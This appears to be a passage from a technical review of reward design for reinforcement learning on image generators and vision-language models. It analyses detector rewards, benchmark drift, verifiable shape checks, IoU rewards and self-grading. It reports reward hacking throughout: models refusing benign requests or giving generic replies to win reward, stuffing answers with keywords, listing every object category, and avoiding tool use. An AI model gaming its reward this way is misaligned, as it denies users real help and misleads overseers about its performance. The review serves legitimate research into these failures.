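| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |

Grounding DINO and HPS have similar accuracies for different reasons. Grounding DINO gave the two images different scores in 59 pairs and was right in 46 of them (78%). It tied on the other 143, and in training a tie does nothing to discourage the deformed version. HPS never ties, but which image it scores higher is close to random on these pairs. The Aesthetic Score was higher for the flawed image more often than for the clean one, so using it as a reward might encourage deformities.

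DeQA scores revealed a loss of image quality in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so the metric can evidently detect general degradation. But it is no better than chance at detecting a bent racket or a third arm. A generator whose DeQA score holds steady may therefore still be producing more deformed objects than before.

### A scorer for deformed objects

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to try to fill the gap. It prompts the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to say whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For the bird above the scissors, HPS scored the flawed picture higher, but ArtifactReward gave the clean one 0.84 and the flawed one 0.48.

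Hong and colleagues improved the question instead of retraining Qwen. They used automatic prompt optimisation with about 200 generated images labelled "clean" or "flawed". In each round, the procedure tests the current question on these images and collects the wrong answers. A language model then suggests possible causes of the errors and rewrites the question. The versions that give the correct labels the highest probability go on to the next round. The question grew from a single vague sentence into one that lists irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

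The accuracy of 0.80 on the 202 pairs is the highest in the table, but Hong and colleagues don't state whether these pairs were separate from the images used to optimise the question. If they overlap, the accuracy is overestimated. The other scorers also weren't adapted to this kind of image.

A better test is whether adding ArtifactReward to the reward improves a generator. Hong and colleagues measured this mainly on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o, with no human raters, scores each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality, and the overall WiScore weights these at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Each cell in the table below gives the result without ArtifactReward and then with it.

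| Reward | Realism, 1B | WiScore, 1B | Realism, 7B | WiScore, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Janus-Pro) | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.359 → 0.380 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.451 → 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.329 → 0.382 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.469 → 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.370 → 0.396 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.485 → 0.512 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.379 → 0.401 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.516 → 0.523 |

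ArtifactReward raised both realism and WiScore in all eight comparisons. With HPS, it also lowered the aesthetic rating, from 0.612 to 0.547 at 1B, probably because the colours became less saturated.

The 1B realism scores in the same table don't support the claim that the original rewards did damage. According to GPT-4o, every reward on its own made the pictures more realistic than those of the untrained model. Hong and colleagues define reward hacking as a loss on the true objective, and this measure shows no loss at 1B. Their supplement does show one at 7B, where HPS training lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and also lowered the WiScore. The detector lowered realism a little and left the WiScore unchanged. The larger model started from much better pictures, so there may simply have been more room for them to get worse.

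Hong and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained models' pictures, and their other two benchmarks also rely on learned judges. ArtifactReward and GPT-4o's realism rating each use a vision-language model to judge nearly the same thing, so some of the gain could come from biases the two models share. The sample pictures look better and the gains in realism are large, but the true improvement is uncertain.

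ArtifactReward is also a learned scorer, so if it is added to the reward, the model can learn to exploit it too. For this reason, Ban, Hsu and colleagues don't add such detectors' scores to the reward in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026). A detector can cancel a picture's positive preference reward, but a picture earns nothing extra for passing.

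Ban and colleagues also tested whether a better preference model would solve the problem. They trained one on about five million human votes between pictures, starting from a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters. During training, they randomly altered brightness, contrast and saturation to make the preference model less sensitive to them. They then used the preference model to train FLUX.2-dev, a much stronger generator than Janus-Pro. The reward kept rising, but actual quality soon levelled off and then fell. PickScore gave the same result.

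This counts against the idea that hacking is only a problem of weak scorers. The exploits Ban and colleagues observed included excessive photorealism, even where the prompt specified a cartoon, and garbled text that the prompt hadn't asked for. Writing had also appeared in DDPO's images three years earlier, but the newer text didn't spell anything.

### Rewards for written answers

A vision-language model can exploit a reward through the wording of its answers. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with Qwen3-VL in four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each item paired an image with a request, and the model was supposed to answer benign requests and refuse risky ones. Yao and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on 2,439 example answers, then trained them with GRPO on 649 items and tested them on another 320.

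The simplest reward, R1, uses the item's label and searches the answer for phrases such as "I cannot".

| Item | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |

A policy that can always tell risky requests from benign ones gains nothing by refusing a benign one. But if it can't tell and estimates the chance of risk at *p*, refusing earns 4.5*p* − 1.5 on average and answering earns 1.5 − 4.5*p*, so refusing earns more when *p* exceeds one third. Of the 649 training items, 234 (36%) are risky. A policy that ignored the images and refused everything would therefore average +0.12, and one that answered everything would average −0.12.

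R1 also deducts 0.01 per word and adds 0.1 if the answer is longer than five words. On a benign item, a six-word reply with no useful content earns 1.5 + 0.1 − 0.06 = 1.54, while a useful 100-word answer earns 0.60, because length is the only difference between them that affects R1.

R2 adds a comparison with a reference answer, which a larger Qwen model wrote in advance. The added term is 3 × √*c*, where *c* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. R2 also gives less weight to the decision to answer or refuse, so answering a benign request earns 0.5. A 100-word answer that contains 36% of the reference's words now earns 0.5 + 1.8 + 0.1 − 1.0 = 1.4, while the six-word reply earns 0.84 if it contains 1%. The useful answer therefore earns more, although R2 doesn't use the image.

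To measure the damage, Yao and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as a judge. It sees the image, the request, the label, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer counts as hacking. Unnecessary refusals, generic replies and short template refusals all count. Two of the measures build on these verdicts:

- The Reward Hacking Rate is the share of the trained policy's answers that the judge labels as hacking.
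- The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate is the same share, calculated only over items on which the trained policy's answer earns a higher proxy reward than the answer the model gave before reinforcement learning.

Suppose the judge labels 40 of 100 answers as hacking, and the proxy reward rose on 50 of the 100, including 25 of the hacking answers. The Reward Hacking Rate is 40% (40 of 100) and the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate is 50% (25 of 50), so the reward rose disproportionately often on hacking answers. Yao and colleagues found this pattern with R1 and R2 at both 2B and 32B, and they conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures.

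The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate doesn't fully support that conclusion because it doesn't account for whether the earlier answer was any better. If training replaces a long useless reply with a short useless one, the reward rises and the item counts as a newly rewarded failure, even though the model also failed on it before training.

Yao and colleagues' direct comparison is better evidence. The judge scored answers from before and after reinforcement learning side by side, on a scale of 0 to 10. With R1, the 2B model's answers scored 0.98 points lower on average after training, and 54.9% of the 32B model's answers got worse. With R2, the average score rose at every model size, but 26.4% of the 32B model's answers still got worse.

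### When checking the image makes matters worse

R3 is a tool-based reward because it adds a check of visual evidence to R2. Before training, a Qwen model lists the objects, people, attributes and actions visible in each image, about 19 entries on average. R3 gives a bonus for mentioning entries on the list and a penalty for content words that appear neither on the list nor in the reference answer. Hacking rates rose despite the extra check.

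| Model size | R1 | R2 | R3 with keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Under these formulas, a policy can raise its reward without looking more carefully. The bonus is 0.75 times the square root of the share of list entries mentioned, and the penalty is 1.6 times the share of unsupported content words. Suppose an answer has 20 content words, 8 of them unsupported, and mentions nothing from a list of 20 entries. Adding five words from the list adds a bonus of 0.375. It also cuts the penalty by 0.128, because the unsupported share falls from 8 in 20 to 8 in 25. After the deduction for length, the reward has risen by 0.45, though the answer may be no more accurate.

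The policy never sees the list, but it can improve its chances of matching it by naming many common things. It doesn't have to state correctly how they relate to each other or to the question. A correct observation can even lower the reward if it uses different words. If the list and the reference contain "sofa" and the answer says "couch", "couch" counts as unsupported.

The increase over R2 is small. At 2B and 32B it is about seven answers out of 320, which chance could produce in a single comparison. However, the rate rose at all four sizes. The difference was clearer on a separate test that included ambiguous requests, where the 2B model's rate was 36.7% with R3 and 30.6% with R2. The results are fair evidence that the keyword check doesn't help and weaker evidence that it does harm.

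Yao and colleagues then replaced the word lists with a vision-language model, which judged during training whether the image supported the answer's claims, this time on questions about charts. A grounded answer scored +2, a partly grounded one +0.5 and an ungrounded one −2, all at half weight. Hacking fell from 10.0% with R2 to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps when the verifier is reliable, and say that only the verifier changed between the two experiments.

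But the task also changed. The keyword check ran on safety requests and the model judge on charts, where the rate was already much lower. Chart answers are mostly numbers and labels that anyone can look up in the image, so evidence of any kind may be easier to reward there. The reward also differed, because the keyword version had a separate penalty for unsupported words.

Another problem is that the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored the chart answers during training and afterwards classified which ones were hacking. Although the two prompts differ, a policy that has learned to produce answers this model scores as grounded will tend to look better when the same model evaluates it. On a test set the size of the safety one, a fall of 1.5 points would be about five answers, so even a slight bias of this kind could explain it.

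A model judge is plausibly harder to exploit than a keyword list, but this is unproven. No one has yet run a proper test, which would use both verifiers on the same task and have people or an unrelated model evaluate the results.

The charts provided a clear case of reward hacking. When Yao and colleagues rewarded only the format of the answers, the reward grew to 4.7 times its starting value, but accuracy grew to only 1.1 times.

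Larger models hacked less under every reward, but a 32B model with R1 still hacked more than a 4B model with R2. Hacking rates rose when Yao and colleagues added ambiguous requests to the data. With R1, the 2B model's rate went from 42.6% to 48.1%. R1 gives +2.0 for refusing an ambiguous request and +0.5 for answering it, so a model gets more reward for refusing, whatever the image shows.

The hacking rate varied with the training algorithm in a stress test with a deliberately bad reward, which gave +5 for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for almost everything else. The rate was 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO, which compares each output with the average of the others in its group. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it was 67.2% for the 2B model and 45.5% for the 8B model. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when the reward is doubtful. At 2B, however, reward rose most slowly with GRPO, so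 part of its apparent robustness may be slower learning. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would be more informative.

### How a detector reward ages

A detector reward can also lose validity without any exploit, because generators change while the detector stays the same. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured this for the original GenEval in *GenEval 2*. They ran its 553 prompts through eight generators released between 2022 and 2025 and asked three people to judge each picture. They collected 23,226 judgements, including those for a second set of pictures made from more detailed versions of the prompts. The table shows the share of correct pictures for six of the generators on the original prompts.

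| Generator | According to GenEval | According to people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| BAGEL | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval's scores were close to human judgement for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. People rated Gemini the best of the six generators, while GenEval ranked it behind Qwen-Image and BAGEL.

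Kamath and colleagues attribute the drift to pictures becoming less like those the detector and CLIP can handle. Some errors come from the position check itself. It is likely to fail a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two objects' bounding boxes overlap heavily.

Better generators would weaken the signal even if the detector's error rate stayed constant. Suppose the detector rejects every incorrect picture but also rejects one in ten correct ones. If half of a generator's pictures are correct, the detector rejects 50 incorrect and 5 correct pictures out of every 100, so 91% of its rejections are right. Once 95% of the pictures are correct, it rejects 5 incorrect and 9.5 correct ones on average, and only 34% of its rejections are right.

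Gemini's results are close to this situation. GenEval rejected 24.6% of Gemini's pictures, while people rejected 6.9%. Even if GenEval rejected every picture that people rejected, about 72% of its rejections were mistakes. In the *EPIC* audit, GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 rejected pictures (84%), which also suggests that most rejections were mistakes.

Kamath and colleagues audited a benchmark and did not train anything on it, but the same errors would distort a reward. When most of the images marked as failures are actually correct, GRPO mainly discourages correct images that the detector misreads, such as those with overlapping objects or unusual viewpoints. Images of separate, fully visible objects on a plain background are less likely to be wrongly marked as failures. This matches the simple, object-centred scenes that Hong and colleagues saw after training with Grounding DINO as a reward.

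Liu and colleagues reached 95% on GenEval with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Kamath and colleagues' figures imply that GenEval marks about one in ten correct pictures from the larger version of the same generator as wrong. If the same holds for the medium version, it could have drawn every prompt correctly in its original style and still scored only about 90%. To reach 95%, it probably also had to learn to make pictures that are unusually easy for the detector to recognize.

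Generators of much higher quality that weren't trained on GenEval score lower on it. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which presents a family of image generators, lists scores of 0.90 for HiDream-O1-Image and 0.89 for GPT-Image-2. It includes them only for reference, because GenEval scores diverge from human preference.

GenEval 2, which Kamath and colleagues designed as a successor, has 800 harder prompts. They combine 40 types of object, half of them from outside MS COCO, with materials, patterns, verbs such as "chasing", and numbers up to seven. People judged up to 96.7% of a generator's pictures correct on the original benchmark, but the best result on GenEval 2 was 35.8%, so there is again a real difference between good and bad pictures for a scorer to detect.

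GenEval 2 replaces the detector with Qwen3-VL-8B. A template turns each object, attribute, number and relation in the prompt into a question, and the score for each question is the probability Qwen3-VL-8B assigns to the right answer. Kamath and colleagues call this method Soft-TIFA. They combine the probabilities using either the ordinary average or the geometric mean, which drops sharply if any one is low. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43.

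Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean scored a randomly chosen correct picture above a randomly chosen incorrect one 94.5% of the time. VQAScore, which asks a single question about the whole prompt, did so 92.4% of the time with the same model.

A vision-language model can become outdated too. Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with three generations of Qwen, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each model agreed well with people on generators older than itself, but less well the newer the generator was. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people declined less, possibly because changes in how pictures look have less effect on simple questions about single objects. Kamath and colleagues warn that it may drift in the same way over a longer period.

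One precaution is to score the results with a second model that had no part in the reward. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), for example, scores pictures on another benchmark, OneIG-Bench, separately with Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B. An improvement in only one score may be specific to that scorer. Even when both scores rise, the two scorers may overlook the same flaw, as HPS and Grounding DINO did with deformed objects.

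## Can a reward be checked without any learned model?

Detectors, encoders and judge models make errors that training can exploit. Fixed code avoids learned perception, but it cannot find a giraffe in a photograph. It can compute a reward when the pictures are simple enough for code to read, or when somebody has stored the right answer in advance.

### A scene that supplies both the prompt and the checker

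In Verifiable Visual Rewards (VVR), Li and colleagues prompt an image generator only for coloured circles, squares and triangles on a plain background. A program first builds a scene by giving each object a colour, shape, size and position. It then checks the scene against a library of 46 constraint types, covering counts, attributes, positions, sizes and contact, and keeps the constraints that hold.

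One such scene has three cyan circles, two yellow squares and two pink triangles. The triangles lie in one row, and there are as many squares as triangles. The program selects some of the constraints that are true of the scene and uses a template to turn each into a phrase. The checker receives the same list of constraints, so no language model has to interpret the prompt.

Starting from a scene also guarantees that some picture satisfies the prompt. This is hard to ensure with randomly chosen constraints, because constraints such as "A contains B", "B contains C" and "C contains A" are compatible in pairs but impossible together. The program also draws the scene and keeps the task only if the checker accepts the drawing and then rejects it once one constraint has changed.

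To find objects in a generated picture, the checker first estimates the background colour from the pixels along the edge. It sorts the remaining pixels into eight ranges of hue, which gives one mask per colour, then removes stray pixels and fills small gaps in each mask. Finally, it groups neighbouring pixels in each mask into connected components and treats each component as a candidate object.

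The program then identifies each shape by measuring its outline. A circle, for example, fills about 79% of the box around it, an upright square fills all of it, and a triangle fills half. If two discs touch and form one component, the program compares the component's area with that of a single object and counts two.

No part of this check is learned by a neural network, but Li and colleagues used 3,947 human decisions to set its color boundaries, such as the one between red and pink. Fixed code can also misread a picture. In one example, a circle that should have been purple fades into pink, so the purple mask covers only the upper part, which the program scores as more like a triangle than a circle.

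In an audit of generated images, the checker matched 454 of 508 clear human verdicts (89.4%). After Li and colleagues used the audit to help recalibrate it, the checker matched 481 (94.7%), but this second result is not an independent test. Two of the four generators in the audit had trained on earlier versions of the reward, so the audit includes the kind of output that GenEval's human check lacked. However, each image tested only one constraint, and a prompt with ten constraints gives the checker ten chances to make an error.

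### The left-of check in numbers

For the prompt "three red circles to the left of two blue squares", the checker finds the centre of each object and averages the horizontal positions within each group. It subtracts the circles' average from the squares' average to get a separation δ, and compares δ with a margin *m*:

decision = 1 if δ ≥ *m*, otherwise 0

partial credit = δ ÷ *m*, limited to the range from 0 to 1

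Li and colleagues use a margin of 12 pixels in their worked example. If the circles average 150 pixels from the left edge and the squares 250, δ is 100, so the check passes with full credit. If the squares average 159, δ is 9, so the check fails with a partial credit of 0.75. If the squares average 140, the check fails with no partial credit.

Even this simple rule involves a choice about what "left of" means. Circles at 40, 60 and 350 also average 150, so they count as left of squares at 190 and 210, although one circle is to the right of both squares. The library has a separate constraint, "all left of", for the stricter reading.

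The exact reward multiplies the decisions for all constraints, so a single failure makes it 0. Li and colleagues use it to measure accuracy. For training they use a dense reward, which combines the partial credits *q* with fixed weights *w* and multiplies the sum by a penalty factor ψ:

r_exact = *d*₁ × *d*₂ × … × *d*ₙ

r_dense = ψ × (*w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*q*ₙ)

When a prompt contains a relation such as "left of", the objects have a weight of 0.55, the relation 0.15, forbidden content 0.15, unmatched objects 0.10 and the background 0.05. The penalty factor includes 0.10 + 0.90 × the count score and 0.25 + 0.75 × the relation score, and it shrinks further if the picture contains anything extra. The table applies these formulas to four invented pictures, with full credit for properties the prompt doesn't mention.

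| Picture | Exact | Weighted sum | ψ | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squares only 9 pixels further right | 0 | 0.963 | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| One circle missing | 0 | 0.959 | 0.850 | 0.815 |
| Squares on the wrong side | 0 | 0.850 | 0.250 | 0.213 |

Without the penalty, a generator could ignore the order and still receive a reward of 0.85. Li and colleagues included the penalty to stop the policy from getting most of the reward by satisfying the easiest constraints.

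### From coloured shapes to ordinary prompts

Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 3,000 updates, which required about 2.3 million generated images. They used two sets of tasks. Each prompt in the easy set has at most one family of constraints and a complexity of at most 20, on a scale that rises with the number of constraints and objects. The circles-and-squares prompt above has a complexity of about 17. The matched set follows the distribution of their benchmark, VVRBench, whose 10,000 tasks reach a complexity of 48.

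The table shows the results, together with those for the same generator trained on GenEval 2's score, either alone or in an equal mixture with the easy tasks.

| Training reward | VVRBench | Hardest fifth of VVRBench | GenEval | GenEval 2 | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.616 | 0.237 | 0.300 | 5.517 |
| VVR, easy | 28.3% | 1.4% | 0.729 | 0.268 | 0.294 | 5.483 |
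| VVR, matched | 46.6% | 21.8% | 0.709 | 0.360 | 0.291 | 5.472 |
| GenEval 2 | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0.688 | 0.454 | 0.297 | 5.523 |
| GenEval 2 and VVR, easy | 21.8% | 1.1% | 0.718 | 0.478 | 0.302 | 5.533 |

The generator learned from easy tasks to satisfy individual constraints but not many at once. On the hardest fifth of the benchmark, its average partial credit for counts was 0.87, yet it got every count right in only 15% of the pictures. After training on matched tasks, the figures were 0.97 and 48%.

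The gain on GenEval is more surprising, because the training prompts named no real objects. The VVR-easy generator scored 0.150 higher on position and 0.103 higher on counting than the generator trained on GenEval 2, which did train on real objects. Training on shapes exercises both skills directly. On GenEval 2 itself, however, training on the easy tasks produced only about a seventh of the gain from direct training.

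GenEval's detector makes errors, so human judgement matters. Three annotators compared pictures from the original generator and the VVR-easy generator for 160 natural prompts, without knowing which model had made which. The VVR-easy generator won 71.6% of the time (95% interval 65.9% to 77.1%), counting ties as half a win. Its advantage was smallest on GenEval's own prompts, where it won 62.9% of the time. These human judgements are stronger evidence than another learned score would be, and they make it unlikely that the generator only learned to draw tidy shapes.

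Training made the images look worse in some ways. The Aesthetic Score and HPSv2.1 both fell slightly, and for a prompt about a vase, the generator drew a flat shape without shading. A reward computed from flat coloured shapes does not account for light or volume. The drops were small, though, and reported without confidence intervals, and the trained generator scored higher than the original on two other preference models, ImageReward and HPSv3.

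Mixing in GenEval 2 brought the shading back and raised both scores above their original values. Annotators preferred the mixture to GenEval 2 alone 58.6% of the time on natural prompts. But adding shapes can displace other training. When Li and colleagues used the easy tasks for half of the prompts in a text-rendering run, text accuracy fell from 0.962 to 0.941.

The method has so far covered only eight colours, three shapes and plain backgrounds, and Li and colleagues trained only one generator with one algorithm. Within these limits, they can make the tasks harder as generators improve, which a fixed set of prompts does not allow. The best model they tested, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, solved 84.5% of a sample from the main benchmark but only 21.4% of a more complex set.

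### Comparing an output with a stored answer

A stored answer lets fixed code score outputs about any image, including photographs, because the code doesn't need to process the image. The simplest check is exact match, the right-or-wrong comparison that vision-language models usually train on. It works for a number or an option letter, but less well for open-ended answers, which may have several valid solutions or deserve partial credit. For this reason, *S1-VL* (ScienceOne AI, 2026), which presents a vision-language model for scientific questions, combines rule-based checks with language-model judges.

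If the task is to locate something, the stored answer is a box that a person has drawn around it. The usual measure of agreement between this box and the model's is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Jiang and colleagues' detector rule also uses IoU.

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If a labelled box is 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size is 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 8,000 ÷ 12,000 = 0.67. If the prediction is 50 pixels too far to the right, the IoU falls to 5,000 ÷ 15,000 = 0.33.

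*GRASP* (2025), a method for locating objects in aerial and satellite images, turns this into a binary reward, with 1 for an IoU above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The two predictions above would score 1 and 0, and a perfect box would score no higher than the one that is 20 pixels off. *GRASP* therefore adds a separate reward for the distance between boxes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends the continuous IoU because a binary score often gives every output in a group the same reward, which gives GRPO no learning signal. In one of its runs, the average IoU rose from 0.321 to 0.881 after 44 steps, then fell to 0.790 by step 84.

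In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the continuous version to train the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to find the object that a phrase describes. The training phrases mentioned only appearance and position. On a harder test that required reasoning about the scene, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.1%, whereas supervised training on the same data lowered it to 54.8%.

A simple reward can train a model more stably than a complex one. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) reports that a reward with six components and 15 adjustable parameters made training unstable because the components partly cancelled each other out. Training was stable when the reward was IoU plus a small bonus for a readable box.

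With several objects, the program must also match predicted boxes to labelled ones. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), a paper on training models for robots, uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing even when the numbers of predicted and labelled boxes differ. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) pairs each labelled box with the prediction that overlaps it most. It then computes precision, the share of predictions that are right, and recall, the share of labelled objects that the model found. A reward needs both, since a model can raise recall just by predicting more boxes.

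Stored answers can also be incomplete. Models that operate computer interfaces are often trained with a rule that gives 1 if a click lands inside the labelled box and 0 otherwise. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, executed the clicks that this rule rejects on two working web applications. About one in five of the rejected clicks on a site for sharing code, and one in three on an online shop, had the same effect as clicking the labelled target. For example, a product's picture and its title may link to the same page.

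These false rejections did little harm in training. When Yuan and colleagues gave credit for the equivalent clicks, a three-billion-parameter model showed no stable improvement across three training runs and four test sets. A model can still learn the task from a rule that rejects some correct answers, as long as it can find the correct answers that the rule accepts. Rules that reward unwanted behaviour are more dangerous than rules that reject some correct answers.

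### Exploiting an exact rule

Shen and colleagues encountered such a rule when they moved from finding one object to finding every object on a list. Their prompts named some objects that were in the image and a few that weren't, and the model had to return labelled boxes. They used mean average precision (mAP), the standard measure for object detectors, as the reward. mAP summarises how precise the predictions remain as the model finds more of the labelled objects in each category, then averages the results over the categories.

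The official evaluation code leaves out categories that have no labelled objects. This makes little difference over a whole dataset, where each category occurs in some image and false boxes lower that category's score. But Shen and colleagues computed the reward one image at a time. Suppose a picture shows two dogs and the prompt asks for dogs, cats and bicycles. A model that marks both dogs correctly gets a reward of 1, even if it also adds two boxes for cats and four for bicycles, because the code ignores both of those categories.

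A model that is unsure what is in the picture therefore does best by listing everything. The trained model did this, and without a KL penalty its answers became much longer during training. On a test with all 80 COCO categories, which penalizes false boxes, it scored 11.8 mAP, down from 14.2 before training.

The repair multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the number of labelled boxes, L_gt, and the number of predicted ones, L_pred:

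reward = min(1, L_gt ÷ L_pred) × mAP

With two dogs and eight predicted boxes, the factor is 2/8 and the reward falls from 1 to 0.25. A model trained with this reward scored 21.1 on the same test. On a second benchmark, OVDEval, the model scored 25.5 before training, 21.7 after training on plain mAP and 31.0 after training with the repaired reward. The gains on both benchmarks are strong evidence that the missing penalty had caused the damage.

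The repaired rule still misses some errors because it compares only total box counts. If the model finds one of the two dogs and adds one box for a cat, the factor stays at 1 and the false box doesn't lower the reward. The factor also encourages the model to leave out uncertain boxes. Training a 32-billion-parameter model raised its precision from 57.3% to 74.0% but its recall only from 47.6% to 48.7%, which Shen and colleagues attribute to more cautious predictions.

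The developers of *S1-VL* had the opposite problem, a model that did too little. Their model can write Python code to crop or enlarge part of an image, then continue its reasoning with the result. They wanted it to use this tool sparingly, so the first reward was

R = 0.5 × answer + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × tool efficiency

The answer term was scored by exact match, and the tool-efficiency term depended only on the number of tool calls. The model received full marks for zero or one call and lower marks for more calls. A judge model scored consistency, which covered whether the reasoning supported the answer and whether any cropped image showed enough to answer the question.

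An answer without a crop could not fail the second part of the consistency check and received full marks for efficiency, so the policy learned never to call the tool. The revised reward gives zero calls an efficiency score of 0, halves the weight of efficiency to 0.1, and adds a bonus of 0.1 for any tool use. The following totals assume a correct answer and reasoning that fully supports it, and the crop scores are invented.

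| Tool use | First reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| No call | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One call, crop scores 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One call, crop scores 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| One call, crop scores 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Under the first reward, calling the tool could at best earn as much as not calling it. The revision ended the collapse, and the tool-training stage as a whole raised accuracy on HRBench-4K, a test with high-resolution images, from 86.4% to 91.4%. But as the last row shows, even a useless crop now earns more than no crop. The reward therefore favours cropping even on questions the model could answer without it, although the developers wanted the model to learn when a crop is necessary.

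The code counted the calls correctly under both rewards. An exact check guarantees only that training applies the stated rule, and here neither version of the rule matched the goal of cropping an image when doing so helps.

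## How does a multimodal model grade its own output?

The rewards described so far depend on a rule written in advance. Self-evaluation replaces some or all of that rule with the policy's own judgement.

The main argument for self-grading is that models often recognise errors they cannot avoid making. *SRUM* (Jin, Niu et al., 2025) describes this gap in unified models, which may correctly judge that a picture doesn't match a prompt yet fail to draw one that does. The model's understanding could then be used to train its image generation.

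Self-grading works only if the model tends to score its correct outputs higher than its incorrect ones for the same prompt. Suppose a unified model draws 100 pictures for the prompt "a mug to the left of a laptop" and gets 40 right. If it approves 90% of the correct pictures and 30% of the incorrect ones, it approves 36 and 18, so 67% of the approved pictures are correct, and reinforcing them helps. If it approves 60% of both kinds, only 40% of the approved pictures are correct, the same as before, so its verdicts don't help. If it confuses left and right, most of the pictures it approves are wrong, and training makes it worse.

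A good result on an understanding benchmark doesn't establish this condition, because the benchmark contains other people's images and not the policy's own errors. Jin and colleagues provide more direct evidence on the unified model BAGEL. On saved image-prompt pairs, BAGEL's scores correlated at 0.58 with those of the vision-language model used for the final evaluation.

The argument is weaker for a model that answers questions about images, because the model already uses its understanding to produce the answer. If it misreads a 40 on a diagram as 50, it will probably misread it again when it checks, but it has a better chance of catching an arithmetic error.

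### A score on request

The most direct method is to show the policy its own output with an instruction such as "rate this reasoning from 0 to 1". A program then reads the number from the reply:

r = the number that the policy writes

A model can rate its own answers with one extra prompt, but the ratings can be coarse. If it rates four answers 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, GRPO gives the last one an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58, exactly as if one answer were right and three were wrong. VQAScore makes finer distinctions by using the probability of the word "yes" as the score.

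Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, tested a related method as a baseline. Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged its own answers, and the verdicts supplied the training signal for direct preference optimisation (DPO), an algorithm that learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected output. Its average accuracy on four visual mathematics benchmarks rose from 49.47% to between 50.27% and 51.18%, depending on the training questions. Another baseline, in which the model answered a question and then checked its answer, left accuracy almost unchanged, at between 49.22% and 50.12%.

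### Agreement and confidence

A model can also supply a reward without giving a verdict. Wei and colleagues' own method, MM-UPT, draws a group of outputs for each question and treats the most common answer as the correct one:

y* = the most frequent answer in the group

rᵢ = 1 if answer i equals y*, otherwise 0

Suppose the policy answers a geometry question eight times, giving 40 five times, 50 twice and 80 once. The five outputs with 40 each get a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0.77, and the other three each get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1.29. If the correct answer is 50, training discourages the two correct outputs.

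Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three sets of questions with the answers hidden, then compared the results with those of ordinary GRPO, which used the answers. The untrained model averaged 49.47% on four benchmarks.

| Training questions | Majority vote | Known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 51.23% | 53.22% |
| GeoQA | 51.97% | 51.65% |
| MMR1 | 53.17% | 53.17% |

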